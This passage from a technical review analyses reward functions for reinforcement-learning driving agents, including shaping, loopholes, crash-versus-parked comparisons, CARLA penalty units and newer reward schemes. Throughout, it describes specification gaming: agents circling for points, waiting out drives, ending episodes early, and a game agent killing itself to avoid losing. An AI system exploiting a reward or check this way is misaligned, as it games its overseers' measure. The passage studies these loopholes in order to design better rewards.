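His example has two end states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The previous state's potential is the same for both, so leaving it out, the last step is worth 100 + 10γ or 1,000γ. The agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and discount factors used in practice are far higher.

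Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the drive stops, including a stop at a time limit. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the destination, the car starts 1,000 m away and there is no discounting. If the car crashes halfway, the last step changes the potential from −500 to 0, so the crash appears to earn 500 points. But the shaping total is then 1,000, the same as for a car that arrives, so the main reward has to distinguish arriving from crashing. Removing the apparent bonus would make shaping favour the car that arrives, but would give up the guarantee.

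Few designers of robot controllers have used potential-based shaping. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping, which lacks this guarantee. Most of the lane-keeping terms in earlier sections are also direct. The reward for progress along the road comes closest to a potential-based one, since it is a difference in position. On a racing circuit, however, the program counts distance across laps, so a car that returns to its starting point still earns the length of the track, as the designer intends.

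### Scoring a circle

A designer can check any reward for this weakness before training by summing it around a loop the car could drive. If the total is positive, the car can collect reward by looping, and the designer can compare the rate with that of proper driving.

In this example, a car drives around a circle of 5 m radius centred on a straight path, at a steady speed and with no slip error. It is scored with the drifting reward from *High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

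- **Position:** the offset varies between 0 and 5 m. The exponential score averages 0.279, which at a weight of 40 gives 11.1 points.
- **Heading:** every point on one side of the path has a mirror image on the other. If the heading error at one is 27 degrees, at the other it is 153. The mirrored exponential gives these equal and opposite scores, so the heading term averages zero.
- **Slip:** the full 20 points.

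Driving in the circle therefore earns about 31 times the speed per step, compared with 100 times the speed for perfect tracking. The slip score alone would still contribute 20 however wide the circle was, although a car that slid on this straight stretch would receive less.

The researchers trained a second agent with DDPG, an algorithm that always picks the same action in the same situation. Early in training, the car often got stuck circling near the start. They didn't begin evaluating this agent until the 200th drive.

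The calculation is consistent with this behaviour but does not prove that the reward caused it. One reason to suspect the reward is that circling can earn more than a short drive. Circling at 6 m/s earns 187 points per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, circling forever has a discounted return of 18,700. A car that tracks the path perfectly at 10 m/s and then crashes has to last 21 steps to earn more, which an untrained agent may rarely do.

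There are also simpler explanations for the circling. The throttle never drops below 60 per cent, so a network that keeps the steering turned hard to one side will drive in circles under any reward. The paper describes DDPG as hard to train because it explores too little, and reports circling only for that algorithm. Circling at 6 m/s also needs a sideways acceleration of 7.2 m/s², close to what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road, and the reward is halved below 6 m/s.

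The same circle gives very different results under other rewards from earlier sections. In the table, v is speed, and all figures are calculated.

| Reward | Circle, per step | Proper driving, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting reward of 2020 | 31v | 100v |
| Drifting reward of 2026 | 9 to 49 | 120 |
| Speed × cosine of heading error | 0 | v |
| Rally reward with distance penalty | −3.2v | v |

The range for the 2026 reward depends on how closely the car matches the planned speed. Its Gaussian heading score turns negative at 47 degrees, so it averages below zero over a full circle. The cosine score averages exactly zero, so with no other positive term the car gains nothing by circling.

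A reward for staying on the track does not distinguish one direction of travel from another. Merton, Delamore and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following*, used one to train a simulated student racing car. The car drove at a fixed 4 m/s and earned one point for every tenth of a second that it stayed between the cones. The drive ended after a lap or when all four wheels left the track. They chose this reward for its simplicity, and note that at constant speed the total roughly matches the distance travelled.

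That distance includes any detours. A 400 m lap works out at 1,000 points, and weaving that makes the path 1 per cent longer adds 10 more, because the car travels further before it finishes. The trained agent steered roughly, with a mean steering acceleration of 57 degrees per second squared, against 4 for a conventional controller that followed the centre line. But a second agent, which inferred its reward from that controller's driving, was almost as rough at 55, so the incentive to weave is unlikely to be the main reason. The researchers report no circling, which the narrow track would have made difficult.

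They also propose a reward that grows the sooner the car reaches a point between the farthest visible cones. This would tie the reward to lap time, but they leave testing it to future work. The formula allows a constant reward for each step before the car gets there, and that constant would have to be zero or negative to avoid rewarding delay.

### Waiting out the drive

The simplest of these failures is standing still. Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022) explain the weights in their CARLA reward in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, and warn that if the penalty for leaving the lane is too large, the car tends to end up waiting until the drive runs out of time.

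Their reward gives one point per step for each metre per second of forward speed and deducts one point per metre of offset. It also deducts 0.1 at every step to keep the car moving. The car loses 1 point for going more than 2 m off centre, which also ends the drive, and 200 points for a collision. The reward also includes smaller penalties for sharp steering and a larger one for exceeding 8 m/s.

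We can calculate the effect of the off-lane penalty using their discount factor of 0.99. The middle row of the table describes a beginner agent that drives for two seconds at 4 m/s, on average 1 m off centre, and then leaves the lane.

| Behaviour | Return, penalty of 1 | Return, penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still on the centre line | −10 | −10 |
| Two seconds of poor driving | 52 | −112 |
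| Driving well at 8 m/s | 790 | 790 |

Good driving earns by far the most reward with either penalty. But the beginner cannot yet drive well, and with the heavy penalty each attempt earns less than standing still. Once it stops trying, it no longer gets the practice it needs to drive well enough to earn more. For this beginner, driving and standing still earn the same reward at a penalty of about 76.

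Gao and colleagues chose the mild penalty, and most of their agents learned to drive. Their weakest, a standard soft actor-critic agent, left the lane in 33 per cent of test drives on random roads. In another 41 per cent, it avoided collisions and stayed in its lane but had earned at most 300 points after 50 seconds, compared with nearly 4,000 for steady driving at 8 m/s. The car may have waited or only crept along in those drives, so a mild penalty may not be enough for an agent that learns slowly.

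### Ending the drive early

If every step brings a penalty, the car instead has an incentive to end the drive early. Suppose the penalty at each step is the square of the car's offset in metres, and leaving the lane brings a penalty of 10 and ends the drive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that stays 1 m off centre forever receives a total discounted penalty of 100, so it does better by leaving at once. Staying in the lane is better only if the car can keep within about 32 cm of the centre, the offset at which the total is also 10.

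The designer may never notice this in the formula, because a perfect driver incurs no penalty and has no reason to leave. The problem affects agents that are still learning. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a case from the video game Road Runner in which the agent killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2.

The agent balancing the bicycle also received only negative reward, but it did not have this problem. Its only penalty came when the bicycle fell, and discounting makes a later penalty count for less, so the agent did best by staying upright as long as it could.

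### What the repairs break

Rewarding progress along the path removes the incentive to circle or shuttle back and forth, provided that the penalty for going backwards is as large as the reward for going forwards. A designer who sets negative progress to zero, perhaps to avoid the trouble with negative rewards, recreates the loophole from the bicycle example. A progress reward also doesn't discourage waiting, since a stationary car receives zero, which is better than a likely penalty.

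Ending the drive when the car stops keeps it from collecting reward by waiting. Vergara ended drives when the speed fell below 1 km/h, which was safe on an empty road. In traffic, the rule has to allow stops made for a good reason, as Toromanoff and colleagues' rule did. A stall rule also does not catch a car that keeps circling. A broader rule could end the drive when the car has made no new progress for some time, but it would also cut off a car in a long queue.

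A narrow corridor around the path can make circling impossible. A car with a turning radius of 5 m traces a circle 10 m across. That circle does not fit in the 6 m corridor set by Vergara's limit of 3 m on either side, but it fits easily within the drifting agents' limit of 15 m. However, an agent kept in a narrow corridor never practises returning from farther out. A narrow corridor also does not prevent reversing, which Vamplew's robot could do.

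Time limits cap the total reward an agent can collect by circling, but circling can still earn more than a short drive that ends in a crash. They also allow a car to sit still until the episode ends. If the agent receives potential-based shaping, the program has to set the potential to zero when time runs out, as Grześ showed.

Deducting points at every step can make circling a losing strategy, but it can also make crashing attractive. If the 2020 drifting reward deducted 200 points per step, circling at 6 m/s would lose 13 points per step, while perfect tracking at 10 m/s would still earn 800. But a car driving parallel to the path at 7 m/s, 5 m away from it, would go from earning about 180 points per step to losing about 20. Hitting a barrier would end that loss, and the published formula has no separate collision penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision penalty would have to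 exceed about 2,000 points to make crashing worse than continuing this way indefinitely. If the car can stop, a penalty that large could bring back the waiting that Gao and colleagues warned about.

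## Safe manoeuvres that score badly

Heavy penalties can teach an untrained agent to stand still, so many designers keep them light. But under a light penalty, a crash can score better than a safe drive that makes no progress or a swerve out of the lane. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues describe eight checks for such errors. Most of the checks need only the reward formula and a few assumptions about the drive. The researchers applied them to rewards from 19 publications and studied ten of these in detail, mostly with help from the papers' own authors.

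### Eight checks

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of for its outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 rewards clearly used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | Two drives that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
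| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits of trained agents that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, but some milder ones, such as the rally car that always kept to the centre |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Things people care about that the reward leaves out | All 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundancy | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights that the designer adjusted until the agent drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
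| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, termination rules and step length | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. Trial and error, for example, may produce a good reward, but its weights suit the learning algorithm and roads used for tuning, and nobody knows how they will work elsewhere. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward favours the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error also explains why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since designers would have noticed them and changed the formula.

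### Shaping in 13 of 19 rewards

The first check applies a textbook rule that a reward should measure what the designer wants achieved, not how the agent achieves it. Of the 13 rewards that clearly broke this rule, four penalised distance from the lane centre. Others penalised changing lanes, overlapping the opposite lane or steering away from straight ahead.

Each of these habits usually goes with good driving, but there are obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies to a car that moves over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

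Real goals conflict too. Braking early to avoid a collision may waste fuel, but if the designer has weighted fuel and collisions correctly, the agent is right to make that trade. A shaping term is different because the agent can increase it while driving worse overall.

Two further rewards were hard to classify. One penalised distance from the lane centre, but another part of the system chose the lane, so the agent's whole task was to keep to it. Knox and colleagues still lean towards calling this penalty shaping, because the agent was instructed to be in the lane, not exactly in its middle.

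Potential-based shaping would have avoided the problem, but eight of the ten rewards studied in detail were shaped without that guarantee. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the reward for the outcome, and only two, by Jaritz and colleagues and by Toromanoff and colleagues, acknowledged using shaping. Only three papers reported the agents' returns. Without the returns, a reader cannot tell whether an agent crashed because it had not learned enough or because the reward made crashing acceptable.

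### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, since a collision seems to have been impossible in the tenth task. The table gives undiscounted returns for four of the nine.

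| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA reward, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Jaritz and colleagues, rally game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Isele and colleagues, intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The first three rewards add points for every metre or every step, so a car that crashes halfway has already collected half the reward of a successful drive. Toromanoff and colleagues' reward subtracts only one point for the crash. On this 1 km route, the penalty would have to exceed 575 points for the parked car to score higher than the one that crashes. A 10 km route would need a penalty about ten times as large, so no fixed penalty can pass this check for drives of every length.

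The check matters when an agent must decide whether to set out at all, knowing the car may not be able to drive safely. People sometimes face this decision in severe weather and leave the car at home. A reward that fails the check may still train an agent to avoid collisions once the car is moving, because staying parked is no longer an option and driving on earns far more than crashing.

### How much crashing a reward accepts

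The third check measures this tolerance by finding the indifference point, the mix of successes and crashes that would earn the same average return as staying parked.

Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to cross intersections where it could not always see approaching traffic. Their reward, one of the two that passed the second check, gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues considered a left turn about 20 m long that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

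- **Success:** 20 steps cost 0.2 and getting across earns 1, for a total of 0.8.
- **Crash halfway:** 10 steps cost 0.1 and the collision costs 10, for a total of −10.1.
- **Not moving:** 100 steps cost 1, for a total of −1.

If p is the share of turns that succeed, the car is at the indifference point when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 = 0.835

This works out at 0.835 ÷ 0.165, or about 5.06 successful turns for every crash. The turn that ends in a crash covers half the distance, so the distance per crash is

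(5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km

An agent that crashed in one of every six turns would therefore score about as well as one that never moved, and an agent that crashed less often would score better.

Changing the assumptions shifts the indifference point somewhat, but the reward stays far from strict. For intersections with a blocked view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. If the turn still takes 4 seconds, the penalty for waiting is then 3 points instead of 1, and the indifference point falls to about 1.9 successful turns per crash. With the 20-second limit and the discount factor of 0.99 applied at every step, it rises to about 6.7.

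For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 travel per crash in the United States. They multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37, a published estimate of the extra risk from alcohol. The strictest of the nine rewards, designed for driving through crowds, had its indifference point at about 1 km per crash. Under that reward, driving would count as acceptable even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

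If the teenagers drive about 2,000 km per crash, Isele and colleagues' reward would have to require 100,000 successful turns for each crash to match even that standard. By the formula above, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000, while a successful turn still earned 1. With a penalty that large, an agent that had just begun to learn would score better by staying where it was.

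### The other lane in the original CARLA reward

A low collision penalty is especially worrying if leaving the lane costs more. The original CARLA reward seems to be an extreme example. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, presented the simulator and trained an agent in it to drive to a goal. At each step, the reward adds up five changes since the previous step:

R = (metres gained towards the goal) + 0.05 × (change in speed, km/h) − 0.00002 × (change in collision damage) − 2 × (change in sidewalk overlap) − 2 × (change in opposite-lane overlap)

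Each overlap is the share of the car's area on the sidewalk or in the opposite lane, from 0 to 1. The paper gives no unit for collision damage, but Knox and colleagues assumed it also runs from 0 to 1. On that assumption, the penalty is 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and 2 points, 100,000 times as much, for moving fully into the opposite lane.

But the simulator measures damage on a very different scale. CARLA's *Measurements* documentation page gives collision intensity in kilogram-metres per second. This is an impulse, which for a car that the collision stops completely equals its mass times its speed before impact. According to the code the CARLA team released for the trained agent, training used older units, in which the same impact produces a number 100 times as large.

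The distance weights support this. The code subtracts 0.01 per unit of distance to the goal, while the paper gives a penalty of 1 per metre. The two weights match only if the old unit was the centimetre.

In those units, a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and stops receives a penalty of

1,500 × 8.33 × 100 × 0.00002 = 25

The released code cuts the throttle above 30 km/h, so this is a realistic speed for the agent. The penalty for the crash is about 12 times the penalty for entering the opposite lane, and even a crash at 2.4 km/h carries the same penalty as entering that lane. The apparent 100,000-fold error was a misunderstanding about units, which the complete description required by the eighth check would have prevented.

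The error could still occur, because the simulator has used standard units since version 0.8.0. A programmer who copies the printed weight into a newer version gets a penalty of 0.25 for the same crash, an eighth of the penalty for the opposite lane.

Pedestrians are a harder case because they are light. If a car at 30 km/h knocks a 75 kg person forward at its own speed, the impulse corresponds to a penalty of about 1.2, less than the penalty for being in the opposite lane. This estimate uses ordinary physics, and the simulator may compute impacts differently. The trained agent hit pedestrians less often than two rival systems in three of the four test conditions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the large penalty for these collisions could explain this.

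The end of the drive may have mattered more than the penalty. A collision ended the training drive, and with ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, driving on at 30 km/h is worth up to 83 points. (The paper omits the discount factor, and 0.99 is the value that its first author thought likely when asked.)

### A charge that comes back

The lane term penalises changes in overlap, so the agent gets the charge back when it returns to its lane. Moving fully into the opposite lane costs 2 points, and moving back earns 2. With the same discount factor, three seconds in the other lane cost

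2 − 2 × 0.99³⁰ = 0.52

This reward strongly favours evasion over crashing. The agent loses about half a point by driving round an obstacle, but hitting it at 30 km/h loses 25 points and all later progress. Damage accumulates over the drive, so the agent never recovers the penalty for it.

The reward hardly discourages driving in the wrong lane. A car that moves into the opposite lane and stays there for ten minutes loses 2 points once, as much as it gains from 2 m of progress. In the town where it had trained, the agent drove only 0.18 km on average between opposite-lane violations, compared with 10.2 km for a conventional system and 33.4 km for an agent that imitated human driving. The small penalty may have contributed, but the agent also drove poorly in other ways. It hit a fixed object every 0.42 km and reached its goal in only 7 per cent of drives in traffic.

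The reward still fails the second check with the units corrected. Knox and colleagues assumed a crash at 60 km/h, for which a 1,500 kg car loses 50 points. This lowers the crashed car's return from 501 to about 451, still far above the parked car's zero.

A later reward for the same simulator, from *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), avoids units altogether. It deducts a flat 200 points for a collision and 1 point for each step outside the lane, so 200 steps outside the lane carry the same penalty as one collision. The drawback is that a light scrape and a head-on crash also receive the same penalty.

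### When an escape ends the drive

A termination rule can undo a sensible ranking of manoeuvres by penalising a safe swerve as a failure. Vergara ended the drive, with a penalty of 10, whenever the car was more than 3 m from the lane centre. A car that moves 3.1 m to one side to avoid an obstacle therefore gets −10. A car that hits the obstacle and stops gets the same score, because driving below 1 km/h also ends the drive. The thesis lists no separate rule for collisions, so a car that scrapes past the obstacle and keeps moving is penalised only for any loss of speed or position.

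This could not cause trouble in his experiments because there was no other traffic on the road. The rule was a sensible way to stop drives that had gone wrong so that the agent could resume from a good position. The problem would matter to anyone who put traffic on the same lap, as Uppuluri and colleagues later did, although they also added a collision penalty.

Other limits are tighter, such as the 2 m limit in Toromanoff and colleagues' reward. A car 1.8 m wide has to move over by at least 1.8 m to pass a stationary car of the same width in the middle of the lane. A 3 m limit allows a gap of up to 1.2 m between the two cars, but a 2 m limit allows only 0.2 m.

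The penalty at the end of the drive also varies. The last two rewards in this table come from the appendix to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

| Reward | Collision | Leaving the lane or path |
|---|---|---|
| Vergara | −10 if the car stalls | −10 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | −1 | −1 |
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) | −10 | −1 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) | −50 | −1 |

The last two designs make a collision worse than leaving the lane, but the size of the difference matters too. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's agent also has a limit of 2 m. It earns up to 4.9 points every tenth of a second and loses 9 points fewer for leaving the lane than for a collision. At that rate, if the evasive car crosses the limit more than a fifth of a second before it would have hit the obstacle, it misses more than 9 points of reward, so the crash scores better.

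### A swerve of 1.2 metres

Smaller swerves can score well even when the reward penalises every centimetre of offset. For example, Toromanoff and colleagues' reward penalises offset and heading error and ends the drive at an offset of 2 m. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h is 1.5 seconds away from an obstacle that sticks out into its lane. The car moves smoothly to one side, reaches its greatest offset as it passes the obstacle, returns to the centre line after 3 seconds and drives perfectly from then on.

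With steps of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, uninterrupted perfect driving has a discounted return of 100 points. The table gives the discounted returns for three responses, calculated from the formula. The target speed in this reward falls as the car approaches an obstacle, so the last column shows the extreme case, in which the target is zero until the car has passed.

| Response | Target speed stays at 40 km/h | Target speed is zero until the car has passed |
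|---|---|---|
| Swerve 1.2 m and drive on | 91 | 77 |
| Drive straight and crash | 12 | −1 |
| Swerve 2.1 m, which ends the drive | 3.5 | −8 |

The 1.2 m swerve loses the agent about 9 points, roughly 4 for offset and 5 for heading error. The penalty for crashing is only 1 point, but a crash also ends the drive, so the agent loses all its later reward, which is worth far more than 9 points. If the drive continued after a collision, hitting the obstacle could score better than swerving. A penalty on offset therefore does not by itself make an agent unsafe, as long as a crash ends the drive and enough reward is still to come.

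The 2.1 m swerve avoids the obstacle but scores worse than hitting it. It ends the drive slightly earlier with the same −1, and loses reward for offset and heading error on the way. The termination rule causes this, since without it the wider swerve would also score far better than a crash.

If the car has time to stop, the formula also favours a third response, which is to stop and wait. Behind an obstacle the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward at every step, and the rule against standing still does not apply there. Waiting forever is worth about 100 points, more than swerving past. This incentive is right in a queue but wrong behind a badly parked van. Toromanoff and colleagues report no agent that waited in this way. A reference path that led round the van would remove the incentive, because following it would not reduce the reward.

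### What the designers can answer

These rewards were for research, and none of the agents was about to drive on a public road. Jaritz and colleagues used a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards. Dosovitskiy and colleagues let all their systems ignore speed limits and traffic lights in the tests.

The more important defence is that an agent may learn nothing from a strict reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' agent was rewarded for every metre gained and practised for the equivalent of 12 days of non-stop driving, but it completed only 34 per cent of the single-turn routes in the town where it had trained. It would have had even less to learn from if it had been rewarded only for arriving. Remonda and colleagues' racing agent, learning from scratch, never finished a lap without a reference path.

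Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy collision penalty can trap an agent that still drives badly. They suggest starting with an agent that can drive reasonably well, or adding shaping openly and keeping it separate from the true reward. Another option is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves, so that by the end of training the agent learns from the strict reward alone.

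They did not train any agents to test this advice. They list among their future work showing that an agent can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks. Until someone shows that for a given task, a designer can reasonably defend the flawed reward because it at least produced a car that moved.

The counts also depend on judgements about what is shaping and which outcomes a reward should include. The returns depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and they leave out discounting, although almost all the papers used it in training. The comparison with drunk drivers sets police-reported crashes against any collision that a simulator registers. People have many minor bumps that they don't report to the police, so the real gap is probably smaller than 2,000-fold, though hardly small enough to change the conclusion.

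The usefulness of the second check depends on which pairs of drives the designer compares. Comparing a crash with a parked car doesn't show how a reward treats evasion, because the two drives differ too much. To test that, the designer has to compare a crash with a swerve that just avoids it, and repeat the calculation for a swerve wide enough to trigger the termination rule.

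## Replacing hand-set weights

A designer who finds that a reward function scores a crash higher than staying parked can raise the collision penalty, but the new value is another guess. Several recent experiments keep the usual driving goals but change how the reward combines them. Others use a language model to write the reward or score the driving.

### A term for risk

*Balancing Progress and Safety* begins with a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the agent is penalized for not making progress, it may eventually earn more reward by driving into the obstacle. The paper attributes this to the collision penalty, which applies only at impact and doesn't cover the risky actions before it.

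The reward sorts the driving goals into levels. The top level has a weight of 1, and each lower level has a quarter of the weight of the one above.

| Level | Terms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress, as a share of the most the car could cover in a step | 1 |
| 1 | Risk, based on distance to other vehicles and obstacles | 1 |
| 2 | Gap to the desired speed and offset ÷ lane width, half each | 0.25 |
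| 3 | Acceleration, steering rate and jerk | 0.0625 |

The agent loses 1 point for each step in which it breaks a traffic rule. It gains 50 points for arriving, or 25 if the car is too far off centre at the goal. It loses 50 points for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed.

The risk penalty for each nearby vehicle or obstacle is

[((x − cₓ) ÷ rₓ)^p + ((y − c_y) ÷ r_y)^q + 1]⁻⁴

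Here x and y are the distances ahead and to the side, cₓ and c_y are the distances at which the two would touch, and rₓ and r_y are the desired clearances. The exponents p and q depend on the type of encounter. Half of the risk term uses fixed clearances of 2 m ahead and 0.5 m to the side. The other half uses the distance the car needs to stop, which at 4 m/s works out at 5.7 m for a stationary obstacle. (For crossing vehicles, this half uses the time to collision instead.)

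The printed formula needs a correction. If the car is directly behind an obstacle, y is zero and y − c_y is negative, but an even exponent makes the result large and positive, so the penalty almost vanishes just before a head-on impact. The program presumably treats negative values of y − c_y as zero.

The researchers trained agents in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights, then tested them on three intersections not used in training. They compared the full reward with two simpler versions.

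| Reward | Success | Left the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate traffic: rules and progress | 34.2% | 23.2% | 42.5% |
| Moderate traffic: plus levels 2 and 3 | 64.0% | 0.2% | 35.5% |
| Moderate traffic: plus risk | 73.1% | 7.3% | 19.6% |
| Dense traffic: rules and progress | 21.2% | 16.7% | 61.9% |
| Dense traffic: plus levels 2 and 3 | 36.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% |
| Dense traffic: plus risk | 48.4% | 12.8% | 38.8% |

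Adding levels 2 and 3, which include the lane-centre penalty, almost stopped the agents from leaving the road. The desired-speed and comfort terms may have contributed. The risk term then cut collisions sharply but sent some cars off the road, probably because it rewards keeping away from other vehicles. The paper calls this a necessary trade-off.

Calculation shows that the weights still rank some outcomes oddly. The penalty for leaving the road is 50 points, while the penalty for a collision at 3 m/s is 37.5. A car half a metre off the centre of a 3.5 m lane loses only 0.018 points per step, so the penalty for arriving too far off centre equals that for 1,400 such steps. A car earns 0.94 points per step at the maximum speed of 6 m/s, but only 0.67 at the desired speed of 4 m/s. A car waiting behind an obstacle loses 0.125 points per step for being too slow, so without discounting, it loses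 as many points in 200 steps as it would in a very gentle collision.

### Safety first, without a weight

The same research group later replaced the weighted sum with a fixed order of goals: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*). No gain in comfort can then compensate for a clear loss of safety.

Their network has a separate output for each goal. For every available action, it estimates the whole range of returns the action might bring, from bad luck to good. The agent then chooses in four steps:

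1. For the highest goal, it puts the estimates on a common scale and finds the best return that any action offers at each level of luck.
2. It scores each action by its average distance from that ideal, so the best possible score is 0.
3. It drops any action that scores worse than another by more than a set tolerance, and treats smaller differences as ties.
4. It repeats this with the remaining actions for the next goal, and finally picks at random among those left.

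Training uses the same filter, so the network learns the value of a goal only from actions acceptable under the goals ranked above it.

For example, suppose a van is parked partly in the lane and the tolerance is 0.2. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Safety | Risk | Lane keeping | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | −1.6 | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Move over and pass | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.9 | dropped |
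| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.7 |

The agent waits because passing is clearly worse for lane keeping, so the filter rules it out before comparing progress. Ranking progress above lane keeping would reverse the decision. The paper reports no such standstill, but the example shows that the order of goals can matter as much as a weight.

The tolerance is meant to prevent a similar problem, in which the agent can give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance and end up standing still. But putting the estimates on a common scale could undermine this protection. If the program rescales them separately for each decision, a trivial difference in safety looks large whenever all the actions are about equally safe.

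The tests again used unseen CARLA intersections, with three training runs per method. The weighted-sum agents had the same reward terms as the ordered ones.

| Method | Success, moderate traffic | Success, dense traffic | Collisions, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, several outputs | 70.4% | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| One output per goal, averaged | 59.4% | 39.1% | 60.4% |
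| Ordered, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordered, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 63.7% | 35.3% |
| Ordered, tolerance 0.2, risk and lane keeping unranked | 79.7% | 64.2% | 34.3% |

With the smaller tolerance, ordering clearly beat the weighted sum. With the larger one, most of the advantage disappeared in dense traffic, so performance is now sensitive to the tolerance instead of to a set of weights. Ranking risk above lane keeping made almost no difference. The ordered agents also kept their lanes better, with lane-keeping penalties 29 to 37 per cent smaller than under the plain weighted sum.

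### Paying only for the route

*CaRL* removes most of the terms instead of reordering them. Its reward at each step is

R = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

Each penalty factor is 1 unless the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. Serious failures end the drive, and T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise. On a 1 km route, a car that moves 4 m in a step earns 0.4 points, or 0.2 if it is speeding and the factor is 0.5. The car earns nothing for its position in the lane or its heading.

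The reward for a route is capped at 100 points, so a car cannot keep collecting reward by circling or waiting. The paper reports that the reward used to train Roach has such a loophole, because it rewards a car for standing at a red light. Some agents learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again. Many later stopped doing this, but at the end of training the agents still slowed down as they approached green lights.

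Under this reward, an agent that crashes halfway along the route still scores higher than one that stays parked, with a calculated 49 points against zero. The paper deliberately keeps T small so that an untrained agent does not lose points for starting to drive.

The paper's main claim is that shaped rewards fail when training uses large batches. A batch is the set of recorded steps from which the algorithm calculates each network update. The paper trained five agents for each combination and measured their driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

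| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The collapse is too large to be chance, but the experiment covers only one shaped reward and one learning algorithm, PPO. The cause is also uncertain. The paper suggests that larger batches smooth out the random variation that helps an agent escape from a poor strategy. But the larger batches also required four times as much driving between rounds of updates, so the agents had fewer updates for the same amount of driving. By the end, those with the shaped reward had started to accelerate but could not yet steer, and more training might have helped them. Fewer updates cannot fully explain the collapse, because the simple reward improved under the same conditions.

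The two rewards scored about the same, 34 and 38, when each was used with its better batch size. The simple reward's advantage is that it allowed much larger training runs. With 300 million steps and batches of 16,384, the agent trained on it scored 64, while Roach scored 22 under its original settings. No agent with the shaped reward received that much training, so the 42-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

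For nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, the researchers also added a constant bonus to the single reward for every moment without a serious failure. Drives in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, so without the bonus, a car that finished early could gain no further reward. However, a car that never moves would also receive the bonus.

### Random weights in self-play

Gigaflow, the self-play system whose lane-centre formula Sisask and colleagues followed, keeps the lane terms but has no fixed weights. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reward each simulated driver for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. They penalise excessive acceleration and jerk, as well as running red lights and stop signs.

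Each driver gets its own random reward weights and receives them as an input, so a single network learns many driving styles. Some drivers are cautious, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Drivers cannot see each other's weights, so each has to cope with unpredictable neighbours. The designer can later choose a different style by changing the input, without retraining the network.

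The trained network drove more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. It also beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without ever training on human driving. These results show that an agent can drive very well with lane terms in its reward, but not that it needs them, since the comparison did not include a version without them.

Learning so many styles takes a lot of training. A full run covered 1.6 billion km and over a trillion steps. A version of *CaRL* trained on a billion steps scored almost as well on nuPlan in reactive traffic, 93.1 against 93.8. Someone still has to choose which weights to use after training.

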